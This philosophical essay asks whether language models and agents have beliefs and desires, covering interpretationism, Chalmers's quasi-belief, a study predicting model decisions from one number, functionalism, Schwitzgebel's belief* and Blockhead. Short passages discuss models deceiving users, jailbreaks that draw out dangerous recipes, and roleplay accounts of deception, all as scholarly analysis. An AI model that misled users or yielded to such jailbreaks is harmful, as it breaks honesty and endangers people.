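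In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real when there is a description of the data shorter than the data itself, whether or not anyone has noticed it. For example, a string of a thousand digits that alternates between 0 and 1 can be described as "01, five hundred times". If ten of the digits are wrong, that description plus a list of the errors is still much shorter than the string. Beliefs and desires are patterns in behaviour, and they too have exceptions. In a passage that appears on the blog New Savanna (2015), Dennett compares them to centres of gravity. Engineers make true predictions with a centre of gravity, although it is not a part they could cut out of a bridge.

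Keeling and Street (2026) apply this idea to the characters that language models simulate. They argue that a character's mind is a real pattern because nobody could predict the character's behaviour both efficiently and accurately without attributing mental states to it. Some philosophers, including Jonathan Birch, think instead that users only project a mind on to the character.

### Why beliefs and desires come in pairs

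A belief does not lead to any particular action by itself. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, but leave it at home if she likes getting wet. Anyone who infers a belief from behaviour therefore also assumes something about desires, and a mistake about one can hide a mistake about the other.

Suppose a doctor thinks that a patient has a disease with probability *p*. Testing does good *B* if the patient has the disease and harm *C* if not. A doctor who maximises expected benefit will order the test when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*). If she orders it, she may think that *B* and *C* are equal and that the patient is probably ill. But she may instead think that *B* is nine times *C*, which lowers her threshold to 10%, and that the patient has only a 15% chance of being ill. One decision is not enough for an interpreter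 to tell which explanation is right, but a long series can be, especially if the interpreter knows what is at stake in some of the decisions.

A chatbot's reply can fit more than one combination of belief and desire. If a chatbot says that Lyon is the capital of France, it may believe this and want to be helpful. It may instead believe that the capital is Paris and want to mislead the user, or to stay in character as someone who is bad at geography. To choose between these explanations, an interpreter would need to see more of its behaviour, such as which city it recommends to a tourist who wants to see the French parliament.

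### What counts as predicting well enough

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have developed a version of interpretationism for chatbots. On their definition, which Smolin and Wilder quote, the hypothesis used to predict a system's behaviour is that it is rational and has certain particular beliefs and desires. In a comment on pauldfr's Substack, Goldstein explains their view of such hypotheses by comparison with tectonic plates, which exist if and only if the best geological theory includes them, but are not merely "as if" objects. Likewise, he thinks, if beliefs and desires are part of the best theory of a chatbot's behaviour, they exist, even if the chatbot has no structured internal representations. Goldstein and Lederman call this "objective interpretationism" because which theory is best doesn't depend on what any observer finds convenient.

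Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* gives three tests for whether a hypothesis explains behaviour well. Its predictions must be accurate enough. It must have *power*, meaning that it makes predictions in a wide range of circumstances that one can specify independently. And it must be *tractable*, meaning that its predictions are easy to derive. A hypothesis can make up for doing worse on one test by doing much better on another.

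One example of a bad explanation is that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground. This explanation is easy to use but has no predictive power, since there is no independent way of telling when the apple wants to fall. By contrast, a friend's desire for coffee explains why she bought one, and also predicts that she won't want another after drinking several and that she may want one tomorrow. An explanation based on atomic physics would be more accurate, but useless for deciding whether to offer her a cup.

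Suppose a user tells a chatbot that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like. The chatbot replies that Lu does research, teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. One correct explanation refers to the training data, the training objective and the resulting weights, but nobody can derive the reply from these by hand. We can predict the reply much more easily by supposing that the model believes Lu is a French history professor and has some general beliefs about such people. Lederman and Mahowald contrast this with older programs that chose each word by how often it followed the last few. An engineer could usually see why those programs produced a particular word, so attributing beliefs to them gained nothing.

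This answers a warning that Shanahan (2022) gave in *Talking About Large Language Models*, soon after ChatGPT appeared. He worried that words like "knows" and "believes" would lead people to see the systems as more human than they are, and recommended that people repeatedly remind themselves how the systems work. The advice is sensible for someone who is about to trust a chatbot as they would a colleague. An interpretationist will say, though, that a description of how a system works is compatible with a description of what it believes, just as neuroscience is compatible with the claim that a friend wants coffee.

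Mistakes need not count against the hypothesis. If the chatbot makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, an observer who attributes that false belief to it can still predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. But if the chatbot then says that Lu is in Tokyo, and next that Lu is a dentist, the observer can't predict anything by attributing a belief about Lu to it. Lederman and Mahowald accept that a model that answered this inconsistently on every subject would have no beliefs.

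### The case that models pass

Coding agents are perhaps the best examples for the interpretationist. Suppose a user reports that a program crashes when someone types a date in the wrong format. The agent searches for the code that reads dates, changes it and runs the tests. One test fails, and the error message points to a different file, so the agent opens that file and revises its plan. An observer can predict most of these steps by supposing that the agent wants the tests to pass and believes at first that the fault is in one file, then in the other. On the same hypothesis, the observer can predict that if somebody moved the second file, the agent would look in the old place, fail to find it and search elsewhere.

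*AI Wellbeing* made a similar argument about an earlier generation of agents, which lived in a simulated town. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agents considered their goals when deciding whether a new observation deserved attention, so someone who knew an agent's goals could make sense of what it attended to as well as what it did next.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They ask mainly whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They think models' behaviour in games suggests the kind of planning that belief and desire involve, but is not decisive. A long coding task seems to be better evidence than most games or conversations, because a model that keeps a goal for hundreds of steps has had many chances to drop it.

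As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise it, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. Cappelen and Dever take these everyday descriptions literally. They argue that answering questions requires knowledge, which implies belief. Making a suggestion is an action, and acting involves intentions. When critics say that models lack something necessary for belief, such as a body or feelings, Cappelen and Dever reply either that models have it or that belief does not require it.

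The argument has the advantage of not needing a theory of belief. But an opponent will object to its first step, because people also say that a pocket calculator or an automated phone line "answers" them, and few conclude from this that it knows anything. To explain why ChatGPT answers in a richer sense, Cappelen and Dever would have to point to the range and flexibility of what it does, which would bring their argument close to the interpretationist's.

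### Names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald offer a further argument, based on reference, against a view they call *bibliotechnism*. On this view, models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and their words only inherit meaning from human authors, as the words on a photocopy do.

Lederman and Mahowald think this works surprisingly well even for sentences that nobody has written before. A model takes the individual words from human text and puts them together in a way that depends on the text having made sense. If its training data had been gibberish, its output would be too. New names are harder to explain this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe them. It produced "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian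 Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although no human author had ever used it for him. In a second case, the model draws a picture out of typed characters, names its parts and describes them. Nobody could have referred to those parts before, because they did not exist.

On the standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for something. If models have intentions, the theory can explain how "Marion Starlight" refers. If they don't, the name's reference must come from someone else's intentions, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates.

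1. *The people who rate answers in post-training.* But models without such training would probably manage the task well enough for their names to have an equal claim to refer.
2. *The developers.* But suppose one team builds a model as a chatbot and another team builds an identical one to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first model's names referred.
3. *The user who writes the prompt.* But a program that generated prompts at random might produce the same prompt by chance, and the reply would still seem to be about Robespierre.
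4. *The reader.* But then meaning becomes too easy to come by. If a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, people could learn about the weather from it, but the croak would not be a word.

They conclude only that the cases provide some evidence for attitudes, which seems about right. The argument works only for people who agree that the new names refer, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that any of a model's words refer. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* accepts that they can but attributes this to the designers' intentions, and its defenders could accept the odd result about the two teams. The reply about random prompts is also weaker than it looks. Ordinarily, a person asks for a new name for a real figure, and so has roughly the right kind of intention. Judgments about a prompt that nobody wrote are too uncertain to provide much evidence.

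### Quasi-belief

Most philosophers reject interpretationism because they think that behaving like a believer is not enough to be one. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers them a way to use the interpretationist's vocabulary anyway. He says that a system has a *quasi-belief* that *p* if its behaviour is interpretable as believing that *p*, according to an appropriate scheme of interpretation, and he defines quasi-desire in a parallel way. An interpretationist would define belief itself this way, whereas Chalmers is stipulating the meaning of a new word.

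The term "quasi-belief" is useful when it doesn't matter whether a system really has beliefs. For example, a programmer may need to know whether a coding agent quasi-believes it is working on Linux or Windows, because the two require different commands. The term does not imply that the agent lacks a real belief. People have quasi-beliefs too, because their behaviour can be interpreted in the same way. Using "quasi-belief" to mean an imitation belief would assume an answer to the question Chalmers meant to set aside.

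Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that the notion of quasi-belief applies too easily. Chalmers agrees that it applies easily, and says that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map, quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain shape. Congdon adds that one could describe ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned users' statements into questions, as quasi-desiring to know more about its users. He finds the difference between ELIZA and a modern model too great to be a matter of degree, and thinks that philosophers will eventually have to say whether models have beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

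The second point is right, but Chalmers never claimed that the new word settles the matter. ELIZA shows how much depends on what counts as an "appropriate scheme". Lederman and Mahowald consider a version of ELIZA that fools someone for an hour. They argue that treating it as a lookup table (a stored list of responses) would still explain its behaviour better, because that hypothesis predicts its mistakes. By their tests, ELIZA does not have even one quasi-desire. The Roomba probably has a few quasi-beliefs, all about one apartment. A claim that a language model has quasi-beliefs is interesting only if it comes with evidence of how many the model has and how well they predict its behaviour.

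### Predicting a model's choices from one number

Smolin and Wilder tested whether an observer could summarise what a model believes about a question in a single number and use that number to predict the model's answers to other prompts.

They used three settings. In the first, the model saw a patient's details from a US health survey, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second was Werewolf, a party game in which players with secret roles try to work out which of them are werewolves. The model read a game transcript from one player's point of view, and the unknown fact was whether another player was a werewolf. In the third, the model read a description of a social science experiment and had to judge which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

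Each setting had 500 cases. For each case, Smolin and Wilder gave the same 16 prompts to nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. In three prompts, they asked how likely the event was, requesting a number in one, a verbal rating in another and a choice among five ranges in the third. In the other 13, they asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of these was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 covered four decision problems, each stated in three ways: as a probability above which to act, as the relative severity of two kinds of error, and as a bet.

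The observer's number for each case is *z*, which lies between 0 and 1 and represents the model's degree of belief. To link *z* to a decision, Smolin and Wilder used the equation

logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(*z*), with βⱼ > 0.

Here *a*ⱼ = 1 means the model answers yes to prompt *j*, and logit(*z*) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)). βⱼ measures how sharply the answer depends on the belief. Together, αⱼ and βⱼ determine the threshold, the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. βⱼ must be positive so that a stronger belief never makes a yes less likely. When the model reports a probability, the equations treat the report as a noisy reading centred on *z*.

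The restrictions are essential because a real number has infinitely many digits, so a complicated enough code could record any behaviour in a single number. Without them, finding a number that fits a model's answers would be no evidence of belief. These equations allow only the simple relation we would expect between how likely someone thinks something is and whether she acts on it.

Suppose that *z* is 0.25 for one of the patients. In the betting version, a model that accepts the bet wins *r* points if the patient is ill and loses one point if the patient is healthy, so it gains 0.25*r* − 0.75 points on average. In general, a model that maximises its expected score should accept whenever *z* is above 1/(*r* + 1).

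| Points won if ill | Threshold | Average gain at *z* = 0.25 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | −0.25 | Decline |
| 4 | 20% | +0.25 | Accept |
| 9 | 10% | +1.50 | Accept |
| 19 | 5% | +4.00 | Accept |

The model should do the same in the other two versions. For example, it should recommend screening if missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient, but not if it is only twice as bad. Real models follow this pattern less strictly. With the thresholds in the right places and β equal to 1, the equation predicts that a model will accept the first bet 40% of the time and the second 57%. If β is 5, it predicts 12% and 81%, which is much closer to following a rule.

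Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations on some of the cases. On new cases, they estimated *z* from the three likelihood reports alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated it from the decisions and predicted the reports. They scored the predictions mainly by *concordance*, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5. For the most capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the models' answers. The predictions were much worse for weak models. Giving the observer a second number for each case did not improve the predictions.

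A harder test was to predict answers in a setting, or to a wording of the decision, that was not used in the fitting. Predictions for the strongest models remained very accurate, but those for weaker models got noticeably worse. For the best models, asking for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were also prone to *framing effects*, meaning that their thresholds shifted when the same decision was worded differently. They often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described acting as placing a bet. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

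The study is good evidence that strong models are coherent in a way that weak ones are not, at least for one-off decisions about a yes-or-no fact. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. They don't try to settle whether belief needs a particular kind of internal state, and they warn against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence as people do. Most of the prompts also told the model to reason before answering, so it could have worked out a similar estimate afresh each time without having any lasting view about the patient. That possibility should concern a representationalist, though not necessarily an interpretationist.

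### Thermostats and risk calculators

An old objection to interpretationism is that it attributes beliefs to things that plainly have none. For example, we can predict that a thermostat will turn on the heating in a cold room by saying that it wants the room to be warm and believes that it isn't. Dennett largely accepted that thermostats have beliefs. He thought that a thermostat differs from a person in how rich its connections with the world are, and that there is no precise point between them at which real belief begins. He did exclude the lectern at which he was speaking, because saying that it wants to stay where it is and believes that it is already there predicts nothing we didn't already know.

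Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* sets a stricter condition than Dennett's for attributing beliefs and desires, which is that the attribution must unite cases that no single mechanical explanation does. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many cues. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but attributing a desire for food unites them. A thermostat does only one thing, and one simple mechanism explains it, so attributing beliefs to it adds nothing. Bennett's condition seems a better rule than Dennett's, and language models appear to meet it. A model can use the fact that Paris is the capital of France in many ways, and these have no obvious mechanical feature in common.

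Smolin and Wilder's experiment needs a condition like this. A medical risk calculator could compute one probability of kidney disease and apply the right threshold to each of the 16 prompts. Its answers would be perfectly predictable from *z*, but it is hardly more of a believer than the thermostat. Results from any one setting are therefore weaker evidence of belief than successful predictions across settings, because the calculator could not handle a different setting, such as a game of Werewolf.

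Other critics imagine a machine that stores a reply for every possible conversation, and so behaves exactly like a thinker without thinking. This case is a problem for any theory based on behaviour alone. Millhouse (2021) suggests a stricter test for real patterns that may help with less extreme examples. On this test, a system has a pattern to the extent that a short computer program could interpret the system as having it. If the program has to be enormous, the pattern probably comes from the interpreter rather than the system.

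### Unstable outputs and borrowed goals

The most serious objection specific to language models is that a single prompt can change what they seem to believe and want. Congdon notes that if a user tells a model to play a villain, its quasi-beliefs "invert instantly". He concludes that the model is making predictions that depend heavily on context, and suggests describing AI systems in terms of their ability to "predict" and "steer" rather than their beliefs and desires.

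The example shows less than he suggests. A villain who plans to poison the mayor needs to know the same chemistry as a doctor who would save him, and both need to know where the town hall is. The prompt mainly changes what the character wants and is willing to say. The model still relies on almost all of its commitments about the world, and an observer who ignored them would predict the villain's plans badly. Some prompts, such as an instruction to play Aristotle, change more of these commitments, but people can also speak for an hour in the voice of someone they disagree with.

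Chalmers replies that a core of consistency is enough. A model can have many quasi-beliefs while lacking them on the subjects where it contradicts itself. Goldstein goes further and treats each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, a view close to Chalmers's own. The villain and the helpful assistant would then be two agents who disagree, and neither would be incoherent. Defenders of this view should acknowledge that the shorter an agent's life, the fewer the circumstances in which anyone can test predictions about it, so the hypothesis that it has beliefs loses some of its power. Smolin and Wilder's results make it less necessary to divide a model into separate agents to explain its beliefs about facts, because their predictions succeeded across separately posed prompts.

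A related worry is that language models get their goals from other people, but where a desire comes from does not affect whether it predicts behaviour. A coding agent wants the tests to pass only because a user asked for that, and the simulated townsperson wanted to hold a party because a researcher had written it into her description. People do not choose to be hungry, and many spend the day pursuing goals their employer gave them, yet these desires still predict what they do. An interpreter can also attribute to the model one lasting desire to do what the user asks, and explain the changes from task to task by changes in what the model believes the user is asking for.

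That answer works only if attributing the lasting desire leads to predictions that could fail. If the only evidence of a request were what the model did, saying "It wants to do whatever it was asked to do" would be no better than attributing to the apple a desire to fall. In practice, an interpreter can read users' requests, and models sometimes refuse them or fail to carry them out. Explaining these cases may require attributing other desires besides a desire to be helpful.

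### Rival interpretations that fit equally well

Quine's translator could end up with two translations that fit everything the speakers did. Dennett allowed that two interpretations of someone's beliefs could likewise predict behaviour equally well. He thought this very unlikely, but said that no deeper fact would then decide between them. The possibility seems remote with people, but ordinary disagreements about language models already involve rival interpretations.

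A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it usually refuses to do, such as give the recipe for a nerve gas. *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?* (2025), from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes two readings of this. The jailbreak may change what the model prefers, or the model may have an underlying drive to play characters and the jailbreak only changes which character it plays. The page favours the second reading, but adds that it probably does not quite make sense to speak of such a model's preferences at all. Dung and Thormann (2026) found that researchers use "roleplay" in several, possibly contradictory, ways when they explain why models deceive. Their paper sets out to distinguish these accounts and find ways to test them.

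Smolin and Wilder's framing effects are a smaller example of the doctor's problem, in which different combinations of belief and desire can explain the same behaviour. A weak model recommends screening a patient but turns down an equivalent bet. It may think the disease less likely when the question is about betting, or it may make the same estimate in both cases but dislike risk. Smolin and Wilder mention risk aversion as one possible explanation, and take no position on whether the effect is rational.

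More evidence would probably break most of these ties. A model that dislikes risk should turn down other kinds of bets too, and one that is only playing a character should return to its usual answers when the role-play ends. An interpretationist can accept a few cases that no further evidence would settle, just as it may be vague whether someone with thinning hair is bald. But such cases will sometimes matter a great deal, because whether a false statement was a lie, a mistake or part of a role depends on what the speaker believed and wanted. If two interpretations really are tied, an interpretationist has to say that there is no fact about whether the model lied.

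## Belief as a functional role or a set of dispositions

Functionalists define a belief by its causal role. Behaviour is evidence of a state with that role, but another system could behave the same way without one. Even if a chatbot's behaviour fits a lie and a mistake equally well, a functionalist can say that there is a fact about whether it lied, because that depends on which inner states produced the statement.

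Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, illustrates the idea with a two-state machine that sells a Coke for ten cents. In the first state, a dime gets a Coke, while a nickel gets nothing and puts the machine into the second state. In the second, a nickel gets a Coke, a dime gets a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. These rules define both states completely without specifying whether the machine works by levers or microchips. Functionalists claim that beliefs and desires are states of this general kind in a far more complicated system, not that the Coke machine has desires.

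### Common sense or psychology

Functionalists disagree about where the description of belief's role should come from. *Analytic functionalists*, such as David Lewis, take it from common-sense platitudes about belief. *Psychofunctionalists* take it from the scientific study of the mind, which has mostly focused on humans.

Lewis adapted a method of Frank Ramsey's for stating such a role without using any mental words. Here is a tiny theory of one belief. When Ana says that she is allergic to nuts, her host comes to believe it. When she asks for dinner, he comes to want to feed her safely. The belief and the desire together lead him to leave out the almonds. If we replace the belief and the desire with variables, we get a definition:

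x believes that Ana is allergic to nuts ⟺ ∃F₁ ∃F₂ [T(F₁, F₂; I₁, I₂, O) and x is in F₁]

Here T is the theory, I₁ is Ana's statement, I₂ is her request and O is leaving out the almonds. In words, x has the belief if and only if x is in the first of two states, where Ana's statement causes the first, her request causes the second, and the two states together cause x to leave out the almonds.

A theory this short is much too easy to satisfy. Block points out that a similar definition of pain would fit a simple machine with artificial skin and a recorded "ouch". An analytic functionalist would add the other common-sense claims about belief, but could describe inputs and outputs only in terms of things anyone can observe. A psychofunctionalist would add experimental findings, and could describe inputs and outputs as signals in nerve cells. A theory that includes more detail about human beings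 is harder for a machine to satisfy.

### What a belief does

The common-sense role of belief has at least four parts:

1. Perception and testimony produce beliefs.
2. Beliefs combine in inference to produce further beliefs.
3. Beliefs join with desires to produce action.
4. Beliefs change in response to evidence.

Whether a language model has states that play the role of beliefs depends on which system we mean. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* distinguishes the *bare model*, which only computes probabilities, from the chatbots and agents that developers build around it.

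| Part of the role | Bare model | Chatbot | Agent with tools and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and testimony | Training text and the current context | Also users' messages, and often images | Also web pages, files and test results that it looks up |
| Inference | Within the computation of one token | Also in written reasoning | Also from notes saved in earlier sessions |
| Action | None | Replies | Also edits, purchases and sometimes a robot's movements |
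| Revision | Only through new training or a new context | Within a conversation | Can also check a claim and rewrite its notes |

Suppose Ana tells a chatbot that she has an almond allergy. It can work out that marzipan is unsafe for her, leave it off a menu, and put it back if she says a new test found no allergy. During that conversation, the chatbot has something that does much of what a belief does. A shopping agent that saves a note about the allergy can also leave marzipan out of next month's order. The model on its own is the weakest candidate for having beliefs, because it does nothing until another program runs it.

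The case that a chatbot has beliefs is weakest when it comes to action. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that producing text can be a form of action, since a person whose whole life consisted of sending and receiving text could clearly have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split some money with a responder, and neither gets anything if the responder refuses. One early version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers as proposer after it had played the responder. A later version's offers did not change, but it asked for less as responder if it had already been the proposer. Their caution about such results seems right, because although earlier rounds affect later choices, a desire should also help to explain what the model does outside the game.

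### Agents that keep written memories

In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that agents with written memories and plans have beliefs on almost every leading theory. Their main example is the agents in a simulated town called Smallville. A program records each agent's observations in a file as English sentences. The language model scores these memories for importance, selects the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which the agent can revise if something unexpected happens. The best candidate for an agent's belief that *p* is a sentence in the file that means that *p*, and the best candidate for its desire that *p* is the sentence "You desire that *p*".

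They then apply the theories to the party planner. On Robert Stalnaker's dispositional theory, to believe that *p* is to be disposed to act in ways that would usually satisfy one's desires if *p* and one's other beliefs were true. The party planner invited every resident and asked what activities they would like, which would tend to produce a good party if its memories were accurate. An interpretationist can also explain what it did that day in terms of beliefs and desires. A representationalist can point to sentences that have content and cause its behaviour. Lewis's functionalism also seems to count these sentences as beliefs and desires, because the designers built the system so that the sentences would work as common sense says beliefs and desires do.

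That last step is slightly hasty, because a file designed to hold beliefs may not actually hold them. If someone added the sentence "Snow is hot", the language model might act on it or ignore it. And most of what the party planner takes for granted, such as that guests need to know the date, is in the model's weights rather than the file. A functionalist should therefore look for beliefs in the file and the model together. This complicates the argument but doesn't defeat it, since the combined system still does the things on the list.

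Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that a psychofunctionalist may deny that language agents have beliefs. People do not remember things by having a separate system score a list of English sentences and read some of them back. If the role of belief includes details of how human memory works, nothing in the agents fills that role.

The usual objection to psychofunctionalism is that it is *chauvinist*, meaning that it denies minds to things that have them. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, write for their journals and enjoy their films. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds process information quite differently from ours. It would be absurd to conclude from this that the Martians had never had a thought.

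A psychofunctionalist could respond by leaving out the details specific to humans, but more machines will fill a less detailed role. Block calls the opposite mistake *liberalism*, which is attributing minds to things that have none. His example is a body like yours with a crowd of tiny men in its head. Each man follows one rule, such as pressing a certain button when a certain light comes on and a card on the wall says "G". Together they reproduce the pattern of causes and effects in your mind. Block argues that every version of functionalism is either too liberal or too chauvinist. For belief, chauvinism seems the worse problem, because it is much easier to accept that this body believes it is raining than that it feels pain.

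### Dispositions on the surface

Dispositionalists hold that having a belief is just having a certain pattern of dispositions, whatever machinery produces them. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, describes someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. She will say so if asked and will refuse to wear them (*behavioural* dispositions). She will think less of a friend's taste after seeing him in a pair (a *cognitive* disposition), and the sight will revolt her (a *phenomenal* disposition, meaning one to have a conscious experience). These dispositions hold only when nothing interferes, so she may keep quiet to spare her friend's feelings, or wear dungarees herself to put off an unwanted suitor.

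Schwitzgebel calls the view *superficialism* because it makes belief depend only on the "surface", which for him includes behaviour and experience but not brain states or the details of cognitive architecture. He compares belief to extraversion. Something in an extravert's brain makes them outgoing, but anyone with the same dispositions would be just as extraverted, whatever was inside their head.

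Schwitzgebel also asks us to imagine that Trina believes that dungarees are hideous, while Jordan has the same dispositions but a different inner structure, so he only "schmelieves" it. We would want a word for what the two have in common. That word would be more useful, and we would use it for new acquaintances, whose inner structure we don't know. Schwitzgebel thinks "belief" is already that word.

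Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, reject this approach and defend a psychofunctionalist theory on which beliefs are inner representations. Schwitzgebel responds to the charge that superficialism is unscientific. He says that studying the underlying structure gives us a science of human, or perhaps mammalian, belief, and that a general theory of belief should not rule out aliens or machines in advance. This is a good reply to anyone who would define belief by details specific to humans, but a weaker reply to the objection that something must explain why the dispositions occur together, and that whatever explains this may be a better candidate for the belief.

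Work on language models gives dispositionalism some support. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that methods for finding beliefs inside a model are too fragile unless researchers ground them in the model's behaviour.

### In-between cases and belief*

Someone can have some of the dispositions that go with a belief and lack others, like a child who says "Daddy is a doctor" before she grasps what doctors are. Schwitzgebel calls such cases *in-between*, and doesn't think there has to be a yes-or-no answer about whether the person has the belief. On his view, a language model without experiences would be an in-between case at best, however closely its behavior matched a believer's.

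People will still want to talk about what such systems think. For this purpose, he introduces *belief\**, pronounced with the asterisk, which requires the behavioural dispositions, and the cognitive dispositions that can be explained in terms of behaviour, but no experience. He suggests that a language model believes* that *p* if:

- it consistently outputs *p*, or something equivalent, when asked directly;
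- it often outputs *p*, or text that fits *p*, when *p* is relevant to another question;
- it rarely denies *p* or its obvious consequences, or professes ignorance of them;
- it commonly draws the obvious conclusions from *p* and its other beliefs* when they matter to what it is writing;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives evidence against *p*.

Chalmers's "quasi-belief" is similar, but he leaves the scheme of interpretation open, whereas these conditions specify what to test. The conditions are deliberately vague, and Schwitzgebel recommends attributing a belief* when doing so is accurate enough for the purpose at hand.

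In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, and gave iron's atomic number as 27. It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. At other times its answer was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Models of the time were very consistent in saying that Paris is the capital of France, and they reasoned well from that fact. Schwitzgebel judged that this was probably enough for a belief* about Paris, but that Claude had no belief* about the position of cobalt.

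Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model, so the example is not evidence about current ones, but it shows why a single correct answer is a poor test. The model ended with the right answer, cobalt, but someone who asked again or asked a related question could not have relied on getting a consistent answer.

### Blockhead

Block argued in 1981 that no amount of good behaviour is enough for intelligence, by which he meant roughly the possession of thought or reason. Two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing every one in which the second party's replies make sense, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. Each time a person types a sentence, a machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. The machine, now known as *Blockhead*, would converse as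 sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the cleverness of any pun it made would belong to the programmer who thought of it.

Belief, like intelligence, seems to depend partly on the processes behind behaviour. Blockhead could answer every question about Paris correctly, but it would be odd to say that it believed anything about the city. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), many courses on the philosophy of AI begin from Block's conclusion about intelligence.

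One response to Block is that nobody could build his machine. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that a table with one reply for every possible 100-word conversation, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, far more than any physical system could store. Block needs the machine to be possible only in principle, so this doesn't refute him, but it does mean that any real system that converses this well must work in some other way. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the fault is in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. This is hard to accept if the programmers have done their job, because they can include a sensible answer to anything a critic might type within the hour.

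A better functionalist reply is that Blockhead fails the functionalist test for belief. When Ana tells Blockhead about her almond allergy, only its place in the list changes. It does not enter a state that could later combine with her request for dinner to produce an almond-free menu, because a programmer has already written that menu into the list.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose a condition to deal with puppets and fictional characters, and it would also exclude Blockhead. A marionette has no beliefs, because the explanation of each of its movements involves the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. Blockhead would fail for the same reason, since a programmer thought of each of its replies. The Smallville agent meets the condition, because the researchers gave it the goal of holding a party but did not decide what it would say to each guest.

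Blockhead is a harder case for the dispositionalist. Schwitzgebel can say that Blockhead, if it has no experiences, is at best an in-between case of belief. But it would meet the conditions for belief*, at least for an hour. He could accept this, since belief* is meant only to help predict what a system will do.

A language model might still be a smaller-scale Blockhead if it stored patterns from its training text and retrieved them. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that it is not a Blockhead of this kind. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't give the answer to 13 × 12, whereas language models can often answer questions unlike any they have seen. In Patel and Pavlick's colour experiment, the model saw 60 examples of colours paired with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then had to name colours from elsewhere. The right name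 was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers had scrambled the pairs at random. When they rotated the whole colour space instead, the model scored 36%, although it was unlikely to have seen the new pairs before.

Some critics reply that a model could retrieve stored answers by approximate matching. A program that has stored the French word *chaton* for "kitten" might give the same translation for "kitty", because the two English words share pairs of letters. Yetman answers that approximate matching still involves representation, because a program that sorts words by their features is already representing those features. This is a good reason to think language models differ from Blockhead, but Yetman takes no position on whether any of their representations are beliefs.

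### A world to check against

Shanahan objects to saying that models believe things because of what they cannot do in the world. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it is Burundi. A simple chatbot gives her the same answer. Bob could look at a map, ask someone who knows or argue the point with her, but the chatbot can only produce more text. Shanahan holds that a system can have beliefs about our shared world only if it can update them in response to evidence from that world. He accepts that a bare model stores knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

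This is a claim about how we should use the word "belief". In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan says he is following Wittgenstein, who studied how people use words in ordinary life. He also says he never meant to claim that a token-predicting system could not have beliefs.

Shanahan also grants that the word "belief" fits better as developers add tools and senses to the model. In the 2024 version of his paper, he writes that the word is "a little less misleading" for a chatbot that consults outside sources, because we can expect it to look for evidence and change its answer. He gives images less weight, since a model that says a photograph shows a dog may be responding to a kennel in the picture. He is cautious even about SayCan, a robot in which a language model suggested steps such as finding a sponge and a separate module judged which steps were possible. SayCan used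 language only in very limited ways, and its language model had learned from text alone.

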